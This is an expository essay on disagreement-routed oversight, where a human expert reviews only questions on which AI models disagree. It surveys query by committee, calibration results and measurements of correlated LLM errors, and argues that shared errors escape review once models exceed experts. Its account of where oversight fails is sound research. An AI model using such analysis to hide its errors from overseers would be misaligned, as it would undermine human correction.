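# Conditions for disagreement-routed oversight to work once AI models exceed human experts

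## How disagreement decides what the expert sees

Disagreement-routed oversight is a method of supervising AI models that produce more answers than people have time to check. The models in a committee each answer the same question independently, and a human expert looks only at disputes, the questions on which their answers differ. The answer the expert picks is the verdict. Researchers already use the method to label data, in projects that treat the expert's label as correct. It is much less clear whether the method would still work with models that know more than the expert, and that depends on where wrong answers can go undetected.

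### The procedure

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used the method to turn scanned French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into tables of doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. The work runs in four steps:

1. Two models from different companies read the same page separately.
2. A program compares their readings field by field.
3. Where the readings match, the program accepts the answer and nobody looks at it.
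4. Where they differ, a person sees the page image beside both readings and decides.

Yi ran two such pairs of models in parallel, each with its own human, and sent any remaining conflict between the two results to a final reviewer. Matching answers settled over 85% of the finished dataset's 13,595 fields in the first round.

The labels can also serve as training data. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked three language models whether passages from company accounts met particular paragraphs of the International Financial Reporting Standards, a widely used set of accounting rules. All three models gave the same label on 55.8% of 20,000 passage-paragraph pairs, and the team kept those labels without human review. Analysts labelled nearly all the rest. The team then used the unanimous labels to train a retrieval model that matches passages to rules,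 and the analysts' labels to train a classifier that combines the three models' outputs. They did not train the three language models on either set, though nothing in the procedure prevents that.

Answers are easy to compare when they are labels and harder to compare when they are free text. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a small model should call on a larger one, counts two answers as equal if they mean the same thing. Under a loose rule, a correct answer and a subtly wrong one may count as a match and never reach the expert, while a very strict rule sends the expert many answers that differ only in wording.

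Disagreement also comes in degrees once the committee has more than two members. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions and scored each utterance by its normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose label c. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each picks a different label, so a project with little expert time can start with the highest scores. Akasukpe and colleagues took the stricter line and sent their analysts every item on which even one of the three models dissented.

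### Query by committee

The idea goes back to 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it in *Query by Committee* to reduce the number of labels a learner needs, not to catch mistakes. Their learner has plenty of unlabelled examples and a teacher who will label any of them. It draws a committee of "students" at random from all the rules that fit the labels seen so far, finds an example that half the students classify as positive and half as negative, and asks the teacher to label it. It then adds the answer to the training data and draws new students.

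An even split is valuable because either answer from the teacher eliminates a large share of the remaining candidate rules. As the committee grows, that share approaches one half, the most a yes-or-no answer can achieve. Randomly chosen examples do worse as training goes on because earlier labels already determine most of the answers. In the two toy problems Seung and colleagues analysed, the learner's error fell exponentially with the number of questions when the committee selected them, but only as an inverse power of that number with random examples.

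*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) reduced the committee to two members and proved a more general version of the result. The algorithm requests a label only when the two predictions differ; otherwise it discards the example and draws another. It stops after enough consecutive matches. The proof assumes that the teacher always gives the correct label and that the true rule is noise-free and among the candidates from which the algorithm draws its committee members.

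These assumptions also make agreement informative. The true rule always fits the teacher's answers, so if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to a question, that answer must be right. A long run of matches between randomly drawn pairs of candidates is therefore good evidence that little error remains. Agreement among language models doesn't guarantee that they are right, because the right answer may be one that none of them would give. Disagreement routing also accepts matching answers as correct, whereas query by committee discards them as uninformative.

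The modern versions do keep the trusted teacher. He et al. explicitly assume that their experts label more reliably than the best language models. This assumption can be doubtful even in ordinary work. In the accounting project, three junior analysts each labelled the same 161 disputed items without seeing the models' labels or one another's, and any two of them agreed on average 65.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.39. The items were selected in a way that made them hard, so these figures probably understate how good the analysts are in general. But the analysts are asked only about disputed items, and most of the 8,837 human labels in that dataset each reflect only one analyst's judgment.

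### What agreement and disagreement can prove

If two models give different answers to a question that has exactly one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and an observer can know this while knowing nothing about the subject. If they give the same answer, logic alone cannot show whether both are right or both are wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal system on this asymmetry. A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), applies it to people who supervise models smarter than themselves.

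The example in the second paper has two graders, GPT-4 and a chatbot benchmark's authors, who each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies and marked the first as better, the second as better, or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel used only the number of times each grader chose each option, and checked every way the 25 correct grades could divide among the three options. No division allowed both graders to reach 50% accuracy on all three. At least one grader must therefore have scored below 50% on at least one option, though the calculation does not show which grader.

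Disagreement alone does not show that either disputant is right, since two different answers can both be wrong. Questions of taste or judgement may have no single right answer, and the human graders of that same benchmark agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel also treats a supplied answer key as the answers of one more test-taker. If the key conflicts with two models that agree, checking for consistency cannot show whether the key or the models are wrong. An expert's verdict has much the same standing once we cannot assume that the expert knows more than the models.

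Agreement between models can still make an error unlikely. How unlikely depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which can only be determined empirically.

### What it means to exceed the expert

A workable, testable definition of "exceeding human experts" is that, on the questions at hand, the committee's models are right more often than the expert, and the expert cannot reliably tell without help whether a given answer is right.

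The second part matters most, because an expert may be able to check an answer they couldn't have found. A person who could never find the prime factors of a very large number can still check a proposed set by multiplying them (with a computer, if need be) and testing that each is prime. The expert can therefore settle every dispute about factoring by arithmetic, even when the models are vastly better at it. A doctor comparing two treatment plans for a rare combination of diseases may have no way to check either plan except to wait and see what happens to the patient.

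Current projects already differ in which of the two abilities they require. The accounting analysts did not see the models' labels, so they had to find each answer themselves. Yi's annotators saw both readings next to the page and only had to check them, which Yi describes as a shift from producer to verifier. The second arrangement should keep working for longer as models improve, at least where checking is the easier task. Its drawback is that people tend to defer to a suggestion on the screen. Yi argues that they defer less when they see two conflicting suggestions than when they see one, which is plausible, but the study does not test it.

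An expert who can neither find nor check the answer alone needs help to reach a verdict. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

### Where wrong answers survive

In Yi's controlled test, on a single directory page of about 380 fields, two errors survived every stage. One was in the printed name "Taibout", which a hyphen at a line break made hard to read. In the first pair, both models read "Taitbout", so the program accepted it and no human saw the field. In the second pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", so the field went to a human, who chose "Taitbout". The two pairs' results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the name.

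The same wrong reading was therefore accepted in two ways. The first was a shared error, in which all the committee members gave the same wrong answer, so no dispute arose. The second was a wrong verdict on a dispute in which neither model was right.

A committee that accepts every match and sends every dispute to a judge has no other routes. Each question ends in one of three ways: the members all give the right answer, they all give the same wrong answer, or they differ. The first outcome leaves no error, so for a question drawn at random

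P(wrong answer left) = P(same wrong answer) + P(dispute) × P(wrong verdict given a dispute)

or, with a letter for each quantity, E = s + d·v. Noorani and colleagues write the accuracy of their own system in the same way, as a part from the answers it keeps plus a part from the answers it hands on. The equation is simple bookkeeping, and it holds whether or not the models' errors are independent.

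The equation also shows how accurate the expert's verdicts must be. Suppose a project skipped the expert and trusted one member of the committee. That member's errors would be the shared errors, s, plus its own errors on the disputes. The shared errors are the same under both policies, so consulting the expert reduces errors only if the expert is wrong on disputes less often than that member is. Noorani and colleagues reach a matching rule for models that consult other models, which is to pass a question on when the party consulted is sufficiently more likely to be right than the answer already in hand. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong does not help much if the party consulted would get it wrong too. In their comparison, a rule that used the small model's true probability of error did worse than one that used only its disagreement with the larger model, as long as no more than 40%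 of questions could be passed on.

Oversight therefore depends on the expert's accuracy on disputed questions, not their overall accuracy. When a committee of two models disagrees, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy on disputes cannot exceed one half, however accurate they are on other questions. An expert who is less accurate than both models overall might still do better than them on disputes, but might not if those are also the questions that people find hardest.

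The equation gives three conditions. The first is that s stays small, meaning that when the models err, they mostly make different errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer is according to another model, and found that this signal weakens when the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. They leave open whether checks between peers can support repeated rounds of oversight as both models grow.

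Spot checks are the obvious safeguard against errors the models share. Yi had a human verify 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed, and found no errors. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a sample of 60 could easily miss an error rate of two or three per cent. Spot checks also rely on a checker who can recognise a shared error on sight, so they become unreliable once the models exceed the expert's level, for the same reason that unaided verdicts do.

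Next, v must stay small even though the judge knows less than the models that disagree. The judge's unaided knowledge is no longer enough to ensure this, so keeping v small depends on the help the judge receives.

The last condition is that training must not raise s or v over time. Training could raise them if, as in the accounting project, unanimous labels enter the training data without review, because any shared error is then treated as correct. Wrong verdicts can enter the same way, and models trained on them may all learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. Some training methods also reward a model for giving the answer that most of its sampled attempts give, which favours agreement whether or not the answer is right.

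Yi calls the two-model design "future-proof", arguing that better models will agree more often, which saves human effort and makes the results more precise. The saving in effort is certain, because d is the expert's workload. The gain in precision depends on which answers the models now give in the cases they used to dispute. If they agree on the right answers, E falls. If they agree on wrong ones, errors that an expert might have caught move from d·v into s, which nobody checks. The agreement rate rises by the same amount either way.

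## Why disagreement can point to error

The number of shared errors in a committee depends on how often its models err on the same questions and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. At any given level of accuracy, the flagged share, the fraction of a model's errors that fall among the disputes, can be anywhere from zero to 100%. Every argument for looking at disputes therefore depends on an assumption about how errors overlap.

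### Wrong answers scatter

The simplest argument is that models that answer a question correctly will agree, whereas wrong answers tend to vary. Two models that correctly name the capital of Australia must both answer Canberra, but two that get it wrong could answer Sydney and Melbourne.

To put numbers on this, take a committee of two models and a set of questions with one right option and three wrong ones. Let e be each model's error rate, b the share of questions that both get wrong, and m the match rate, meaning how often the two pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. Then

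shared errors: s = m·b

disputes: d = 2(e − b) + (1 − m)·b

flagged share: 1 − s/e

The first term of d counts the questions that only one model gets wrong. The second counts those that both get wrong in different ways. Here are three possible committees:

| | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model errs on | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Both err on | 1% | 6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong answers match | 33% of the time | 60% of the time | 90% of the time |
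| Shared errors | 0.33% | 3.6% | 1.62% |
| Disputes | 18.7% | 10.4% | 0.58% |
| Share of one model's errors missed | 3.3% | 36% | 81% |

Committee A's models err independently. Both are wrong on 1% of the questions, and their wrong answers then match by chance a third of the time. Disagreement routing works very well here, missing only 3.3% of each model's errors, and a third independent model would reduce that share to about 0.1%. The share also depends on the number of answer options. On yes-or-no questions two wrong answers always match, so Committee A would miss 10% of each model's errors.

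Committee B's models are just as accurate, but their errors overlap, which can happen without any copying because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model guesses wrong half the time on the hardest fifth of the questions and never errs on the rest. Each still errs on 10% of questions overall, but both err on the same question 5% of the time, five times the figure for Committee A. Questions that contain a trap also raise the match rate by drawing both models to the same wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a small example from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both failed 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as often as their separate answer patterns would predict.

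Neither model is more accurate in B than in A, and the number of errors that nobody will ever look at rises from 33 to 360 in every 10,000 questions. To someone who sees only the disputes, B looks like progress because the expert's workload falls by almost half.

Committee C's models are much more accurate, and most of their remaining errors are shared, so the flagged share falls from 64% in Committee B to 19%. But the number of shared errors also falls, from 360 to 162 per 10,000, so C is still the better choice if all errors are equally serious. A low flagged share means that routing adds little to the models' own accuracy, not that the answers are getting worse. It becomes alarming when the shared errors are serious, because extra effort on the disputes won't catch them.

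An expert reviewing the disputes would not notice the collapse. In Committee C, each model is wrong in about 66% of the disputes, compared with 52% in Committee A. An expert who finds an error in every dispute has no reason to suspect that four out of five of a model's errors occur where the models agree.

Committee C also leaves the judge little to fix. In 18 of its 58 disputes per 10,000 questions, both models are wrong, as with the "Taibout" entry in Yi's directory. A judge who can only choose between the two answers can't get those right. Even a perfect judge would leave 180 wrong answers, compared with 200 from using one of the models without oversight.

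Gorbett and Jana tested whether a second model can identify a model's errors better than the first model's own uncertainty can. They used MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of exam questions, trivia and school mathematics. On all three, the probability that the second model assigned to the first model's answer was the better signal of error. This is plausibly because a model shows no uncertainty when it is confidently wrong, while a model with different gaps in its knowledge may still assign the answer a low probability. All three benchmarks have answer keys, so the result is not direct evidence about questions that no expert can mark.

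The argument from scattering also depends on each question having exactly one right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with people who had classified the same texts using a codebook. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a held-out human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the humans. Some disagreements therefore arise because the codebook doesn't settle the question, not because a model made an error. These mostly waste the expert's time while models are below expert level, but once models exceed it, the expert may be unable to tell an ambiguous question from one that is too hard for them.

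### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Under some conditions, disagreement also measures the total number of errors, including undisputed ones. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training neural networks. The two networks in a pair had the same design. In the most striking experiments, they also had the same training data and differed only in their random starting point or the order in which they saw the examples.

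Jiang and colleagues then counted how often the two networks gave different labels to new images. This rate could be anything from zero, if the networks make identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never err on the same image. It was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different starting points were wrong on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%. Networks that also had separate training data were wrong on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

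The explanation they offer is calibration. Imagine that a large number of networks trained in the same way, called an ensemble, vote on whether each image shows a cat or a dog. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all the images on which a fraction q of the networks vote "cat", a fraction q really are cats. Now take that group of images:

1. Two networks drawn at random disagree when one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
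2. A fraction q of the images are cats, and a random network calls them dogs with probability 1 − q.
3. The other 1 − q are dogs, and a random network calls them cats with probability q.
4. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

If 80% of the networks vote "cat", for instance, both rates are 32%. The same holds for every value of q, so averaging over all the images gives

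expected disagreement = expected error

In a calibrated ensemble, the true label behaves like the vote of one more randomly drawn network, so a network is as likely to disagree with the true label as with another network. The proof holds for any number of classes and any type of model. Jiang and colleagues show that when calibration is imperfect, the error rate and the disagreement rate differ by no more than the calibration error, which measures how far the vote shares depart from the true frequencies. This limit is loose in practice. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different starting points, the calibration error was 0.098, but the two rates differed by 0.030.

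This result helps oversight less than it may seem to, because knowing the number of errors does not show which answers are wrong. If d equals e in the two-model formulas, the committee still misses a fraction m/(1 + m) of each model's errors, which is exactly half on yes-or-no questions, where m is 1. Committee B nearly satisfies the equality, with 10.4% disputes and 10% errors, and it misses 36% of errors. The equality would let an overseer estimate the total number of errors without an answer key, and so estimate how many the disputes miss. For Committee C that estimate would be badly wrong, because its disagreement rate of 0.58% is less than a third of its true error rate.

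The equality also holds only on average. It would hold for each image if every image were either so easy that all networks got it right or so hard that they all guessed at random. Jiang and colleagues report that earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal had already ruled this out. The networks disagreed more than they erred on many images and erred more than they disagreed on many others, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. The second group is the problem for routing, because the networks tend to agree on a wrong label for those images.

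Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raised a more basic objection. They showed that the expected disagreement rate is just the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. If p_k is the share of votes for class k on some image, the chance that two random members disagree is

1 − Σ p_k²

and the true label appears nowhere in this expression. They give an example in which class A is correct 70% of the time but receives only 20% of the votes. The predicted error rate is then 32%, and the actual one is 62%. The equality is therefore a restatement of the assumption that the ensemble's prediction about itself is accurate, and checking that assumption takes labelled data from the very questions one wants to assess. Anyone who has those labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and added a caveat about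 the circularity to their final version after seeing a draft of the objection.

Calibration measured on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes pictures from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration is thus least reliable where disagreement is high, which is where an overseer most needs it.

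Yet in the same experiment, the error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, even though the calibration measures could not account for this. Disagreement remained a good way to rank groups of images by error rate, but it became a less reliable estimate of how many errors they contained.

Jiang and colleagues' own test on unfamiliar data gave mixed results. They used PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, the equality roughly held for most pairs of training and test styles but failed for three, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. Nobody could have identified those three from the disagreement rates without labels.

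Moving from questions that experts can mark to questions they cannot is a shift of this kind, and probably a larger one. The committees also differ. Jiang and colleagues drew their networks from a single training procedure, whereas a committee of language models usually contains a few products from different companies with overlapping training data. The theorem would cover such a committee if it were calibrated, but past expert level we have no independent way to check this. I would therefore treat a low disagreement rate on such questions as very weak evidence of a low error rate, though I would still expect answers to disputed questions to be wrong more often than average.

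### Guarantees from learning theory

Learning theory has firmer results because it assumes what the image experiments had to measure. In the setting that Freund and colleagues analyse, the true rule is drawn at random from the same distribution as the committee members, so it is effectively one more member. The probability that a randomly chosen surviving rule is wrong about a new example therefore equals the probability that two such rules disagree about it. The same equality appeared in the image experiments 24 years later.

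This is why a long run of matches can serve as a certificate. After n labelled examples, the algorithm stops once it has seen more than

(1/ε) · ln(π²(n + 1)² / 3δ)

matches in a row, where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate and δ is the tolerated risk of failure. With ε at 1%, δ at 5% and 50 labels so far, that comes to about 1,200 matches. If two surviving rules still disagreed on more than 1% of examples, a run that long would have a probability of less than one in 100,000.

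Freund and colleagues also worked out how much the error bound loosens when the committee is drawn from the wrong distribution. If no set of rules is more than λ times as likely in reality as the learner assumes, the bound grows by a factor of λ². With λ at 10, a bound of 1% becomes 100%, which no longer limits the error at all. If the learner gives no weight to a set of rules that might well contain the true one, no value of λ is large enough.

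Perfect selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener studied in 2010, is a closer theoretical counterpart to disagreement routing than query by committee, which discards the cases where its members agree. As *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes it, the learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree. If the true rule is one of the candidates and the labels are correct, the rules can't all agree on a wrong answer, and the only drawback is the number of questions the learner declines to answer.

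Avoiding all errors can require a very large number of referrals. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) relates this number to the "star number" of the set of rules. The star number is the largest number of examples for which the set contains one central rule and, for each example, another rule that differs from the central one on that example alone. If the star number is finite, the learner can keep its referrals over T questions to at most the star number times log T. If it is infinite, no strategy that avoids all errors can guarantee that referrals become rare. This is because when every question has its own rule that differs from the central one, the answer to one question eliminates only one of those rules.

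In practice, a committee with a very broad set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but some of its hypotheses will disagree on almost everything, so the expert ends up answering most of the questions. A committee of three language models is a tiny set that often agrees and costs little to consult, but there is no assurance that any of the models is right.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same idea to a system that acts in place of an expert and can ask the expert for help. This imitator keeps many models of how the expert behaves and reweights them whenever the expert acts. At each step it considers only the most plausible models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability. For example, if one plausible model gives options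 A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator picks A with probability 40%, B with probability 30%, and asks with probability 30%. When the models agree completely, no probability remains, so it never asks.

A parameter α decides which models count as plausible, with a smaller α admitting more of them. If w is the weight that the imitator initially gives to the correct model of the expert, that model stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Writing θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

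E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum on the left runs over an unlimited number of steps, so it can stay finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge also provably remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This matters for disasters that no one can undo, because the imitator never gets to restart.

Their example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator chooses among about half a million models of the agent's habits, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop fitting their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run. That is about 4% of requests, because clients ask for a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps. The proven bound is far weaker than the performance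 in these runs. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in this example, the right-hand side exceeds 10⁴², so the theorem shows that questions eventually become rare but gives no useful estimate of when.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to avoid irreparable mistakes and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, an agent that does not ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is assumed to belong to a class simple enough to learn, the rate of questions can approach zero while the agent does almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, with an algorithm that asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

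### Which assumption fails first

These guarantees need a correct hypothesis in the set and a reliable source of answers. Language models fail to meet the first requirement well before they pass expert level. Agreement proves correctness only if, on each question, at least one committee member is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, all four models answered six of the 46 science questions incorrectly, although the answer key may be wrong on some of them. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first requirement is often unrealistic even for their much larger collections of models, since no computational model of a person will match the person exactly.

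This assumption is already false to some degree, so it does not suddenly break when models reach expert level. It could become more accurate as models improve. While experts still know more than the models, they can use spot checks to measure how far it is from true.

Once models exceed human experts, there is almost by definition no reliable source of answers, except on tasks such as factoring, where an expert can still check an answer. Without that source, spot checks stop working too, which hides the other problem.

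In the theory, a single wrong answer from the expert can lead to many errors. A learner that discards every rule that conflicts with the expert's answers will discard the true rule the first time the expert is wrong. The remaining rules may then agree on wrong answers to many questions, so the learner will not ask the expert about them.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this failure because its target is the expert's behaviour, including the expert's mistakes. Its guarantee of close resemblance to the expert can hold however far the expert falls behind. That resemblance is valuable for avoiding actions the expert would never take, but much less useful for getting correct answers from models that know more than the expert, because a successful imitator would also reproduce the expert's errors.

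Freund and colleagues left open the problem of a teacher who sometimes gives wrong labels. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most occasional random slips. But an expert facing a question beyond their ability is likely to give the same wrong answer each time, and a colleague with the same training may well give it too.

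## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure how often language models err together on questions with answer keys, mostly from multiple-choice benchmarks. The quantities that matter are again b, the share of questions both models get wrong, and the match rate m.

### Matching wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the match rate for more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

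When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM and for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

A few pairs were nearly copies of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. A project that paired them for diversity would have accepted wrong answers to more than a fifth of the questions because the models agreed on them.

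Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to find which pairs of models match most often. On HELM, it predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared company adds only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy adds five points, less than a shared company (seven) or a shared architecture (eight). Accuracy therefore predicts matching errors even across companies, but much more strongly on HELM.

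### CAPA, a measure of missing disputes

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure their similarity. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which compares two models' agreement with that expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

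The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to each answer option. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, then

c_obs = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

This is the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(n − 1)

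where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option and n is the number of options. The first term covers the cases in which both are right, and the second covers those in which both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

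When each model puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA is the fraction of expected disputes that never arise. The observed dispute rate is then 1 − c_obs, and the expected rate, 1 − c_exp, is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Of the three hypothetical committees, which have error rates of 10%, 10% and 2%, Committee A has a CAPA of 0 because its models err independently. Committee B has a CAPA of 0.44 because its models disagree on 10.4% of questions, while independent models would disagree on 18.7%. Committee C has a CAPA of 0.85.

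An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong. It therefore counts two models that always give different wrong answers as identical, although a committee of the two would send every question to the expert. CAPA counts them as disagreeing.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models had clearly higher CAPA on both benchmarks, and the trend also held within subject categories.

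This means that as models improve, their disputes disappear faster than we would expect from their accuracy alone, so the disputes are likely to contain a shrinking fraction of the remaining errors. The total number of shared errors need not increase, as Committee C illustrates.

Goel and colleagues conclude that question difficulty explains little of the trend toward more similar mistakes in better models, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. If the trend arose because better models had mastered the easy questions and failed only hard ones, models should be much more alike on hard questions than on easy ones, but they were only slightly more alike. The trend was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, which suggests that training is part of the cause. Switching to a different architecture, such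 as Mamba, did not seem to restore much diversity.

### What a second model still catches

Models can share many errors and still expose many others by disagreeing. Gorbett and Jana ran their test of a second model's surprise at an answer with seven small models from five families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The second model only reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. Its surprise is

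exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

where T is the number of tokens. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, the second model's surprise averaged 0.727, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.595. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap was smaller, at 0.623 to 0.584. On TriviaQA without a source passage, the first model's own uncertainty did better, at 0.779 to 0.750.

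Gorbett and Jana included a much simpler baseline, in which the second model also answers the question and the signal is whether the two answers differ. This is disagreement routing with a committee of two. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points.

| Signal that the first model is wrong | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
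|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| First model's ten samples differ in meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Second model's answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Comparing answers worked better than measuring surprise on all four tests. Measuring surprise is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, since the second model does not have to write anything.

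The last row also sets a minimum for the flagged share. For a signal that is either on or off, the AUROC is the average of the fraction of wrong answers it flags and the fraction of right answers it does not flag. The second fraction cannot exceed 100%, so the flagged share is at least twice the AUROC, minus one. This minimum is 51% on MMLU, 56% and 58% on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 80% on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and two wrong answers seldom match.

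These figures are encouraging, but they cover errors made by the weaker model in each pair. A committee of the best available models has no stronger member to expose what they all miss. This may not matter on MMLU, where the second model's surprise worked about as well for evenly matched models as for unequal ones. It mattered a good deal on TriviaQA, where surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy differed by one point.

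Confident errors are the ones for which a second model should be most useful. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied them with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that call for written answers, including trivia, translation and summarising. They sampled several answers per question from each model and rated how similar the answers were in meaning. A model's score on a question is

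average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and the group's

A high score marks a model that keeps repeating itself while the rest of the group gives other answers.

The score separated wrong answers from right ones best on the questions where the model was most consistent with itself, and worst where it was least consistent. In the 5% of cases where the model was most self-consistent, wrong answers had significantly higher scores than right ones. The gains were largest on tasks with a single correct answer. Two samples from each of the five models predicted errors better than ten samples from one model, so the improvement did not come from drawing more samples.

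Hamidieh and colleagues used another model, Llama-3-70B, to mark the answers. This probably makes the method look better than it is, because an error that the marker shares with the whole group counts as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers overrate less accurate models for this reason, especially those from their own company. Goel and colleagues found that nine model judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A project therefore cannot safely estimate how often its models make the same mistakes by asking another model to mark the answers.

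### How little repetition proves

One model that answers the same question many times would be a cheaper committee. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests how far such agreement can be trusted. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between the size of the majority and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Larger majorities were right more often, but not often enough to make a large majority trustworthy.

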